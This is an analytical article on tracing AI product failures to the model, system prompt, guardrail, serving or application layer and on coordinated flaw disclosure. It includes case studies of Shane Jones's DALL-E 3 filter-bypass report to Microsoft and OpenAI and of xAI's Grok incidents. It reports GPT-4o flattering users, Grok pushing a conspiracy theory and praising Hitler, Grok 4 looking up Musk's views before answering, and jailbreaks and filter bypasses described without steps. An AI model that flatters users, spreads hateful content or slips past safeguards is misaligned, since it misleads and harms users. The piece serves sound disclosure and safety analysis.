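# Locating an AI flaw across the model, guardrail, system prompt and application layers

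## The parts of an AI product and the path of a flaw report

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, has several parts, called *layers*, that people can change separately. The central layer is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to input. The other layers are hidden instructions, safety filters, the servers that run the model, and the application that people use. Different companies may control different layers of one product. Whichever layer fails, the user may see much the same thing, such as a wrong answer, an odd refusal or a stranger's private details.

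An outsider who finds such a failure has to work out which layer produced it and whom to tell. Software security has had a routine for disclosing flaws for decades, but it was developed for products with a single maker. How well it suits AI depends on how the layers fit together.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into the chat window on a shoe shop's website. The window is part of the *application*, the product around the model. The application also includes the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, the tools it can use (such as an order lookup), the permissions those tools carry, and the default settings. The shop or the software firm that built the chatbot can change all of this, and on a website a change reaches every visitor as soon as the developer deploys it. The customer sees the chat window and its text, but not which records the order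 lookup can fetch.

The application places a *system prompt* before the customer's words. This is a set of instructions that the customer usually never sees, such as "You are the assistant of a shoe shop. Discuss only shoes and orders." Its author is normally the *deployer*, the party that offers a product built on a model, often one made by someone else. Because the prompt is plain text, it is probably the quickest layer to change. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Within four days the company had made a first fix by rewriting the system prompt, according to an OpenAI employee quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

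Outsiders can see at most part of this layer. Willison could compare ChatGPT's old and new prompts only because a user had extracted both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of its prompts, but its *System prompts* covers only one version per current model, for some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the other versions. The published prompts apply to Claude's own apps but not to the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. The same question therefore reaches the weights with different text in front of it, depending on which *surface*, or means of access, the user chose.

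Many products also have a *guardrail*, a filter or classifier outside the main model that can block or alter its inputs or outputs. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers are separate AI systems. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply and the user is notified. Fable and Mythos users can therefore get answers of different quality to the same question, even though the main model is the same.

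Whoever runs a guardrail can change it, whether that is the lab, the deployer, the cloud host or a specialist supplier. Adding a word to a blocklist takes minutes, while a new classifier needs training. US export controls kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls followed a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new filter, which also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

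Whether an outsider can tell that a guardrail has been triggered depends on its operator. Fable 5's switch to Opus comes with a notice. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that it withdrew the policy only after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

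The customer's question then reaches the *serving stack*, which is the hardware, software and settings that run the weights and return text. The software splits the text into tokens (short chunks, often parts of words), processes them alongside many other people's requests, and applies settings such as the maximum answer length and how randomly words are chosen. A lab may run this layer itself or leave it to a cloud host. Whoever runs it can change a setting or send traffic to different machines without changing the model's name. Outsiders can see little of this beyond the speed, error messages and returned text.

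At each step, a model's weights turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. The serving stack picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, but anyone with enough hardware can retrain a copy of a model whose weights are public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists retraining, changing the architecture and redefining the model's purpose among the possible remedies for a model's problems, none of which is quick. Going back to an earlier version is much faster. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update on 28 April, three days after its release, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The next day, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for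 free users, in a post that appears in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Outsiders can download public weights and study them, but they can study a closed model only through its answers. Cattell and colleagues add that users of a model behind an API cannot see which version answered them, and that nobody outside the provider can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed.

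An output filter may then check the draft answer. If the filter replaces the draft with a polite refusal, the customer cannot directly tell that refusal from one produced by the model itself. Finally, the application displays the result or acts on it. For the parcel question, the model's first output is probably a request to run the order lookup, which the customer never sees. The application runs the lookup, adds the record to the conversation and sends the conversation through the same steps again before an answer appears in the window. The interface can still cut that answer short or attach it to the wrong conversation.

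### One company or four

When a lab offers its own chat app, one company can hold every layer. A startup's product can easily involve four.

| Layer | A lab's own chat app | A startup's app on a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Application | the lab | the startup |
| System prompt | the lab | the startup |
| Guardrail | the lab | a third-party filter supplier |
| Serving stack | the lab | the cloud host |
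| Weights | the lab | a model developer |

Real arrangements can be more complicated. For instance, the host may add its own filter, and the startup may retrain a copy of the model. The user sees only one brand name. The startup can inspect its own code and prompt, but not necessarily the host's settings, and it can hardly ever inspect the developer's training.

Knowing the model's name therefore helps little in finding where a failure arose. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting systems and proposes a better one, gives the example of Claude, which people can use through Anthropic's website, the API, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the reporting forms in the survey have a field for the model's name but collect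 the rest only as free text, if at all.

### Flaws and vulnerabilities

The established word for a security problem in software is *vulnerability*. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of such problems since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE programme, which gives each recorded vulnerability a public identifier, uses a stricter definition, which Cattell and colleagues quote. It requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

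Both definitions fit if a stranger can trick the shoe shop's chatbot into printing a customer's address. They fit badly if the chatbot invents a refund policy or gives worse answers to customers who write in Turkish. The shop would want to know about these problems too, even though neither involves an attacker.

*Flaw* is a broader term that also covers these cases, but its definition is less settled. Cattell and colleagues define it as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the AI system. The second definition is more useful for tracing failures through layers because it covers the whole system. Under the first, an order lookup that fetches too much would not count as a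 flaw, since the model behaved as its designers intended. Under the second, a vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can exploit.

The wider word has an unclear boundary, because everyone expects a machine-learning system to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy, repeatable way round the filter is valuable. Some failures are unacceptable even once, while others matter only when they happen often. Vendors decide for themselves which failures to accept reports about. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that many of their disclosure policies exclude jailbreaks and hallucination (confident invention).

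### Coordinated disclosure and its single vendor

*Coordinated disclosure* means privately reporting a flaw to the party able to fix it, then publishing it once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. Publication is delayed because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than it helps users.

In a simple case, a researcher finds a vulnerability in a program that opens PDF files and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the program. The vendor checks that the problem is real, ranks it against other reports, and develops and tests a patch. The vendor and researcher then publish an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier so that everyone can refer to the same problem, and the organisations that run the program install the patch. If the researcher cannot reach the vendor, or the two are in dispute, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. CERT/CC reduces the process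 to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know? The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

Most of this depends on the vendor. According to CERT/CC, the vendor is usually best placed to fix the problem at its source, and the researcher's main task is to work out where to send the report. Older guidance makes the same assumption. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, observes that both the foundational work on disclosure and the ISO standards deal mainly with one researcher and one vendor. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) tries to fill the gap by covering cases that involve more parties.

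The gap exists because much software has more than one maker. Many products include shared libraries, which are ready-made code that somebody else maintains. The library's maker is *upstream* (it supplies a component) and the makers of the products are *downstream* (they build on it). CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes how a fix for a library inside the Android phone system historically travelled from the library's developer to Google, then to the phone manufacturer, then to the mobile network, and finally to the phone. Each extra step makes the fix less likely to arrive in time, or at all.

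In other cases, several products contain the same mistake independently, so there is no common upstream supplier to write the fix and each vendor has to repair its own product. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to protect their encrypted connections properly, and it dealt with thousands of vendors over them. Such a mistake can last for years when vendors don't tell each other about it. FIRST cites "httpoxy", a weakness in a common way for web servers to run programs. Someone found it in 2001, but nobody investigated it widely across the affected products until 2016, when attackers were already exploiting it. That investigation produced fourteen CVE identifiers.

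Software vendors have established practices for these situations. They keep an inventory of the components they use and know whom to contact upstream and downstream. A vendor that receives a report about someone else's library passes it to the library's publisher or to a coordinator, so that other users of the library also learn of the flaw.

An AI product resembles the library case in that the model developer is upstream and everyone who builds on the model is downstream. Reporters also make the familiar mistake of spotting a problem in one system without checking other vendors that may share the weakness, as Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute describes in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

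The comparison fails at an earlier step, though, when someone has to find the faulty component. In CERT/CC's example of a shared library, someone notices a vulnerability in a product and then traces it to a library inside that product. With ordinary software this can be laborious, but engineers can read the code and rerun the failing case. Someone outside an AI product often has no code to read and no fixed version to run, and the same question can produce a different answer the next time. Multi-party coordination practices are most useful once somebody knows which component is at fault, and with AI that is often in dispute.

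CERT/CC has met an extreme version of the problem. It published a note that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier mislabels them. CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent had not put it into anyone's product and there was no list of the companies that had. Its *Why We Wrote This Guide* cautiously concludes that the traditional model, which treats the vendor as the best party to fix a problem, may not suit at least some problems in AI.

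### Cause, repair and responsibility

"Whose flaw is this?" combines three questions: which layer caused the failure, which layer can best repair it, and who is responsible for it. Combining them does little harm when one company makes the whole product, because every answer points to that company. When several companies make the product, the answers can point to different companies.

This example returns to the shoe shop, with invented details. The shop bought its chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a model that a developer hosts. The system prompt instructs the model to give a delivery address only to the account holder, and for a year the chatbot complies. Then the developer replaces the model with a new version. A stranger types in an order number and claims to be picking up the parcel for a friend, and the chatbot prints the account holder's home address.

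The cause is in the weights, because nothing else has changed and the old version withholds the address in the same conversation. But the application is the best place to fix the leak. The order lookup gives the model a full customer record no matter who is asking, and the software firm can make it require a login first. No version of the model could then reveal an address it never received, whereas retraining would take longer and would probably make the leak rarer without ruling it out. The customer will complain to the shop, which collected the address, promised to keep it private and put the chatbot on its website.

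The leak required both the new weights and the open lookup, and removing either would have kept the address private. If we treat the year of good behaviour as the baseline and ask what changed, we blame the weights. A security engineer who asks what a sound design would have looked like will blame the careless lookup. Requiring a login would have stopped the leak whichever account is right, so the success of that repair wouldn't show that the lookup was the real cause.

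The GPT-4o episode shows the same thing in a real product. The OpenAI employee Willison quotes blamed the system message that the update launched with. The company still rolled back the model, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promises further work on training, system prompts and guardrails. Because these repairs cover three layers, nobody could tell from them which layer caused the failure.

OpenAI at least controlled all the layers it proposed to change. In the shop's case, a researcher who wrote only to the model developer might get a correct diagnosis but no repair, and each of the three companies could, with some justification, refer the researcher to another. Researchers who report flaws in AI products have had similar replies. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) recounts that vendors almost universally accepted responsibility for the model itself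 but treated everything else as out of scope, including prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads).

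## DALL-E 3 inside a Microsoft product: a report passed from deployer to model developer

A deployer can also treat the model as out of scope and send the reporter to the model's developer. Microsoft did this in December 2023 to one of its own engineers, Shane Jones, who had found a weakness in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's new text-to-image generator. People could use DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, or Microsoft's own image tools, including Bing Image Creator, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot Designer.

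### From a closed ticket to the Federal Trade Commission

Jones was testing DALL-E 3 on his own initiative when he found a way around some of the filters against harmful images. On 1 December he told his managers, who asked him to also file the report with Microsoft's internal security desk, according to his account to GeekWire. The desk replied the same day that it monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that his report did not seem to affect either. It referred him to OpenAI's website and closed the case.

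Jones submitted the details there on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, saying the weakness was still unfixed and urging the board to suspend DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's products and API. Microsoft had an observer on that board, so he told his managers about the letter. Soon afterward, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post, and he did. The lawyers never explained why, Jones (2024) writes in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached.

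In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that often used Microsoft Designer, another product built on DALL-E 3. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington State's attorney general. He called the images an example of the abuse he had worried about, though he did not say that their makers had used his technique.

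By February his main complaint had become that Copilot Designer produced disturbing images from harmless requests, which he described in an internal post that drew more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool or, failing that, to add warnings and rate its Android app for ages 17 and over. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to say more, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*.

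### What the two companies denied

Microsoft and OpenAI both answered the January letter through statements to GeekWire. Their accounts and Jones's differ as follows.

| | Jones | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness lay | OpenAI's deployment of DALL-E 3, and products that use it | An OpenAI product | No position on this |
| What happened to the report | Microsoft closed it within a day; OpenAI did not reply | Microsoft pointed Jones to OpenAI, and a senior product leader also passed the report on | OpenAI investigated as soon as it received the report |
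| Whether the technique worked | Yes, against some of the filters, and still on 14 December | Not against the filters in any Microsoft image tool | Not against OpenAI's safety systems |

The accounts of how the report was handled are mostly compatible, since OpenAI could have investigated without writing back. Microsoft's reply is awkward, though, because the company first said it had recommended its internal channels to Jones so that it could test his concerns before he went public. It later added that he had been right to go to OpenAI, or at least that it had encouraged him to, because the report concerned an OpenAI product. Jones had in fact tried an internal channel and been sent away. Microsoft also gave no date for the senior leader's message to OpenAI.

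The disagreement about whether the technique worked is harder to resolve. Each company vouched only for its own filters. Microsoft's denial covered its image tools. OpenAI's covered "our safety systems", and the safeguards it listed were those in the model, in ChatGPT and in the DALL-E API. Together, the denials seem to leave nowhere for the technique to work, so Jones may have been wrong, but he could also have been right even if both denials were accurate.

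One reason is timing, since a technique that worked in December, the month Jones was describing, could have failed by the time someone at Microsoft tried it. In the week before his January letter, Microsoft had announced that it had strengthened its safety systems because of the Swift images. Neither company said when it ran its test or on which version.

The word "bypass" is also ambiguous, because it can mean getting past one safeguard or all of them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's account of how it prepared the model for release, describes several successive safeguards. ChatGPT can refuse a request, classifiers check the user's messages, and blocklists catch particular words. ChatGPT then rewrites the prompt to fit OpenAI's rules, and other classifiers check the finished picture. Someone could get past the blocklist and still be stopped by the last check. Jones claimed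 to have bypassed only "some" of the safeguards.

That can't be the whole explanation, because he also wrote that the technique let people create disturbing, violent images. Perhaps no filter was set to stop those images, in which case an engineer could honestly report that nothing had been bypassed. The system card offers some support for this. OpenAI's internal evaluations before launch focused on demographic bias, sexual imagery, unintended sexual imagery and public figures, but not violence.

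Only OpenAI answered Jones's broader argument, which was about the weights. He thought adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough, and asked OpenAI to start by removing harmful material from the training data. OpenAI replied that it had worked to filter the most explicit content out of that data. The system card adds that OpenAI had loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images, compared with those for DALL-E 2, and relied more on narrow filters for things like graphic sexual content. It did this because the broad filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. But the model was probably also trained on more violent and sexual material than stricter filters would have let through, which makes the products built on it depend more on their guardrails.

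A fairly small experiment would have settled most of this by running the technique on the same day in ChatGPT, the API and Microsoft's tools, and recording which filter, if any, stopped each attempt. OpenAI's outside testers had used both ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI noted that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. Jones could have compared the products himself, but he didn't specify in his letters which one he used. Only the companies could have checked the filter logs, and they published a conclusion without the test behind it.

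So his first complaint points to a guardrail, and his description suggests OpenAI's. Whether the weakness was real in December 2023 remains unresolved.

### The "car accident" images

The second complaint is stronger because it involved no trick. Jones typed "car accident" into Copilot Designer, and one of the pictures showed a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. The words "pro choice" produced pictures of demons eating infants. CNBC reporters used the standard version of the tool and reproduced almost everything he described, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

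Jones attributed these images to the model and cited OpenAI's system card as proof that both companies had known about the problem. The passage he quoted says that harmless prompts could occasionally lead to suggestive pictures, particularly of women, but it is about an early version of DALL-E 3. OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% in the launched version, using prompts chosen to provoke the problem.

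Part of that improvement came from outside the model's weights. When OpenAI's classifier detects a sexual image, the system resubmits the prompt with a special flag, and the classifier steers the model away from such content as it generates a replacement. If Microsoft ran DALL-E 3 without this second pass, or with a more lenient threshold, its customers would have seen more sexual images than ChatGPT's users did, even though the weights were the same. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was the DALL-E model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems. If he was right on both counts, Microsoft could have made the repair in its own product even though the cause was in OpenAI's model.

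There is another suspect, which Jones's letters do not consider. ChatGPT expands vague requests into detailed ones before DALL-E 3 receives them, and OpenAI found that early versions of this step overdid it, sometimes adding people to scenes. "Car accident" is about as vague as a request can be. If Microsoft's tool had a similar step, the woman may have entered the picture as text, before the image model drew anything. (The underwear would still need explaining.)

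The text that reached the model would show whether this happened. To measure the model's own share, an engineer could submit the two words alone a few hundred times, with no rewriting or filters, then repeat the test through ChatGPT and through Copilot Designer. The rate of worrying images in the first test would reflect the model's weights, and the differences in the other two would show what each company's other layers added or removed. Jones sent Microsoft's board more than 200 worrying images, which is enough to show that the problem existed but not how often it occurred, because he did not report how many ordinary images he had also generated.

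Microsoft acted within days of the March letters. By 8 March Copilot was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), and refusing to draw children with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Users who tried a blocked phrase saw a notice that the system had "automatically flagged this prompt", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. The wording suggests that a filter checked the user's text before it reached the model.

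The prompt "car accident" still produced disfigured bodies and women in revealing clothing, according to ForkLog's report on CNBC's tests. This is roughly what one would expect from a fix that filters text, because the prompt is innocent and the fault appears only in the image. A text filter can stop the bad images only by refusing everyone who wants an ordinary picture of a car accident. Checking the finished images would suit the problem better, as would changing the model.

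We can't tell from the new blocks what caused the images, but we can tell that Microsoft had a relevant layer of its own. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying the company was working to "further strengthen our safety filters". Microsoft knew about this layer before Jones filed his ticket. In mid-November 2023, it had blocked certain terms in the same image tool after people used it to make pictures that infringed Disney's rights, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023).

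A weakness in DALL-E 3 posed no obvious threat to Microsoft's network, so the security desk was right about its own job, but its response did not help establish whether Microsoft's filters would catch the results. Other parts of the company were better placed to look into that. In October 2023 Microsoft (2023) had launched a bounty programme that covered Bing Image Creator and paid researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. The company also had an Office of Responsible AI, to which Jones reported several problems. He says its address forwarded mail to five employees and gave him no tracking number, and that a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him such reports never reached the product team.

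### Would Microsoft accept the report now?

Microsoft has since changed its bounty rules on other companies' components. The November 2024 bounty rules for Copilot listed flaws "based on third parties" among the submissions that typically earned nothing. In December 2025 the company announced a policy called "In Scope by Default". Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) says that a critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable effect on the company's online services is now eligible for an award, whether the faulty code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* says that Microsoft had by then received more than 300 additional reports under the policy and paid out over $800,000.

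The wider scope is for security vulnerabilities. For those, the answer Jones got, that the flaw is OpenAI's, is no longer a sufficient reason to turn a report away. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms last updated 20 November 2026) require a flaw in third-party software to have a security impact on a Microsoft service. The standard awards recognise four impacts: gaining privileges one should not have, exposing information, running code on someone else's machine, and spoofing (posing as someone or something else). A violent picture is none of these, and the guidelines exclude content problems from bounties altogether.

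Researchers can now report content problems to Microsoft through the same portal as vulnerabilities by selecting "AI derived harm". Under its classification of AI flaws, Microsoft then decides whether the problem is in scope for investigation, but does not give it a severity rating. The categories include graphic sexual material and content that incites or glorifies violence. The classification focuses on finished services, which would include a public image generator.

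Microsoft would probably accept a report of Jones's bypass under these terms if he showed it producing such images in a Microsoft product. If he showed it only in ChatGPT, Microsoft could still reasonably send him to OpenAI. The "car accident" pictures are a less clear case because a woman in underwear beside a wreck may not count as graphic sexual material, although Microsoft says its list of categories is not exhaustive. Neither report would earn a bounty, and Jones would be ineligible anyway because the guidelines exclude Microsoft employees.

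The order of reporting now matters for outsiders whose findings do have a security impact. Microsoft pays for a third-party flaw only if the researcher has not reported it to the affected vendor and no outside bounty programme covers it. Someone who followed the advice Jones received and wrote to the model's developer first would give up any award from Microsoft.

A researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft cannot count on the developer hearing about it. The guidelines allow, but do not require, Microsoft to share a report's contents with another company, without the researcher's identity. Microsoft must first notify the researcher and get the other company's written promise not to take legal action. Some proposals for AI flaw reporting would require deployers to forward the reports they receive.

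## Grok in 2025 and 2026: failures traced to instructions, code, model and filters

Jones had to deal with two companies, whereas Grok involved only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI trained the models, wrote their system prompts, ran the chatbot and owned X, the social network where most people encountered it. Between May 2025 and January 2026 Grok failed in public four times, and xAI attributed each failure to a different part of the product.

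On X, people can tag the @grok account in a post, and the bot reads the thread and replies publicly. They can also use Grok privately inside X, on its own website and app, or through the API.

### May 2025: an unauthorised instruction

On 14 May 2025, @grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what users asked. One user who posted a picture of a dog got a long reply about murdered farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When users complained that this was off topic, the bot apologised and then returned to the subject.

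Within two days xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" of the bot's prompt on X, which had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, IT-Online reported. The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

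xAI had given a similar explanation in February. Users had found that Grok was under instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts both incidents.

The company offered little evidence in May beyond its own word, but the symptoms fit its explanation. Unchanged weights wouldn't account for a sudden fixation on a single subject, whereas one added sentence in the instructions can easily push that subject into replies about dogs and baseball. Grok also claimed in several replies that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, but this is weaker evidence because a chatbot can invent reasons for its behaviour.

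A second failure that week is harder to trace. On 15 May, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general, but xAI had not said whether the prompt change and the answer were connected. If so, an instruction written with South Africa in mind had affected answers on a subject it probably never mentioned, and how widely an instruction affects a model's answers depends on the model's training.

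### July 2025: sixteen hours of old instructions

On 8 July @grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter to Musk from 16 members of Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time that day.

The company's explanation, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces, was far more detailed than the one in May. xAI said that at about 11 pm on 7 July it had updated code upstream of the bot. The update unintentionally added retired instructions to the ones Grok was meant to receive, and these stayed in force for 16 hours. The fault xAI named was therefore in the application's code, and it affected the model by adding text to its instructions.

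xAI ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part and hold the rest fixed, to find out which of the old instructions mattered. The results pointed to three lines. The first was an instruction to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and the third was to answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever leaning a thread already had, including hate speech.

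xAI deleted the instructions and reran simulated versions of the threads that had set the bot off, to confirm that the problem had gone. It also restructured the system and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It made two further claims. One was that no other service using a Grok model had been affected, and the other was that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

Outsiders had first suspected a different instruction. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Willison guessed that this line and a neighbouring one had caused the problem. He later added a correction because xAI had blamed text that was not in its published prompts.

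xAI's version fits the timing better. The published line was in place by 6 July, and the worst posts came on 8 July, within hours of the code update. Grok 4, the next model, also had the published line in its prompt a few days later, and the complaints about it were of another kind. Still, both sets of instructions were probably in force on 8 July, and they push in the same direction. xAI gave no figures from its ablations, so nobody outside the company can tell how often Grok produced hateful replies with each line removed, or whether the published line was present during the tests.

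### Does a bad instruction clear the model?

"Independent of the underlying language model" could mean that the change happened outside the weights, which is true on xAI's account because the company altered some code without retraining anything. It could also mean that the weights played no part in the result, which is a much bigger claim.

There are two good reasons to take the bigger claim seriously. First, the failure affected only one service, if xAI is right about the others. People were using Grok models elsewhere during the same 16 hours without the old instructions, and if the weights alone had caused the Nazi posts, similar text would have appeared there too. Second, the failure ended once the instructions were gone.

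The end of the posts does not clearly show that the old instructions caused them, because other things changed too. The posts stopped on 8 July because xAI turned the bot off. By the time it was running normally again, xAI had removed the old instructions, but it had also restructured the system and written a new prompt, and on 9 July Musk released Grok 4 to replace Grok 3. The reruns of the original threads are better evidence because they presumably changed only the instructions, but xAI published the conclusion without the results.

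If xAI's account is right, the outbreak would not have happened without the old instructions. That doesn't mean the same instructions would have had this effect on any model. xAI could not have established that with its ablations because, as far as its account goes, every run used Grok's own weights.

The wording of the instructions is the best evidence on the other side. None of the instructions in xAI's published list mentions Jews, Hitler or race. They call for humour, bluntness, scepticism towards the media and a human tone. The candidates for what turned that into praise for Hitler are the threads Grok was reading and its training. xAI blamed the threads, which is plausible for many of the posts, since users were baiting the bot. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting.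 Training is also supposed to stop a model from taking the bait when users do offer it. On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a fault in the model than in a code path.

The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt update at all. He argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism, and that if it could do so to Grok, xAI had taken a looser approach to safety than its competitors. Bicking did not report testing this. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that Grok had trained partly on posts from X. He also said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how chatbots respond, which makes it less obvious that a competitor's model would have responded differently to such a change.

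A fairly simple experiment could test Bicking's claim. Testers would give Grok 3 and several other companies' models the full text that @grok received on 8 July, including the old instructions and the threads, many times each. People who didn't know which model had written which reply would then count the hateful ones. If the other models failed about as often as Grok, the instructions would be enough to explain the outbreak, and xAI's claim would be roughly right. If the other models mostly declined, and the testers had ruled out output filters as the reason, the difference would lie in how xAI had built or trained its model. Running every model without the old instructions as well would show how much those instructions had added to each model's hateful replies.

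Nobody appears to have published such a test. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the closest attempt, a New York Times experiment on political slant. Reporters asked Grok 41 questions from an opinion survey through the API, using system prompts that xAI had published on different dates. They also tested a business version without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much like those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

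That result supports xAI's account a little, because it suggests that Grok's weights alone were not unusually slanted. But the experiment did not test ChatGPT or Gemini with xAI's instructions, which is the comparison that matters here. The reporters also used published prompts, which did not include the lines xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July. And a survey about government and the economy is very different from a thread full of antisemitic bait.

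The Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI presumably did not intend the leftward shift. This finding bears on the weights, because the most natural explanation is that an instruction triggers associations the model learned in training, which the instruction's writer can only partly predict.

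So xAI was probably right about what triggered the July posts, but it has not shown that the model played no part. This matters to developers who build on Grok's API, because they write their own system prompts and may well ask the model to be funny, blunt and in tune with the user. If such instructions could unusually easily push Grok 3 into producing similar posts, deleting three lines from xAI's own bot did not fix the problem for those developers.

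### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Within days xAI blamed a model for a failure. Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning log displayed in the app showed that the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

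Willison found no explanation in the system prompt, the most obvious place to look. Grok recited the prompt when he asked, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. A recited prompt may be incomplete, but Willison noted that this one expressly allowed Grok to reveal its instructions, so xAI didn't seem to be hiding them.

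Grok's responses also varied with the wording of the question and between users. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit, searched more widely and produced a table of arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison's best guess was that Grok needed no instruction to search for Musk's views when asked for its opinion, because it could identify itself as Grok, made by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner.

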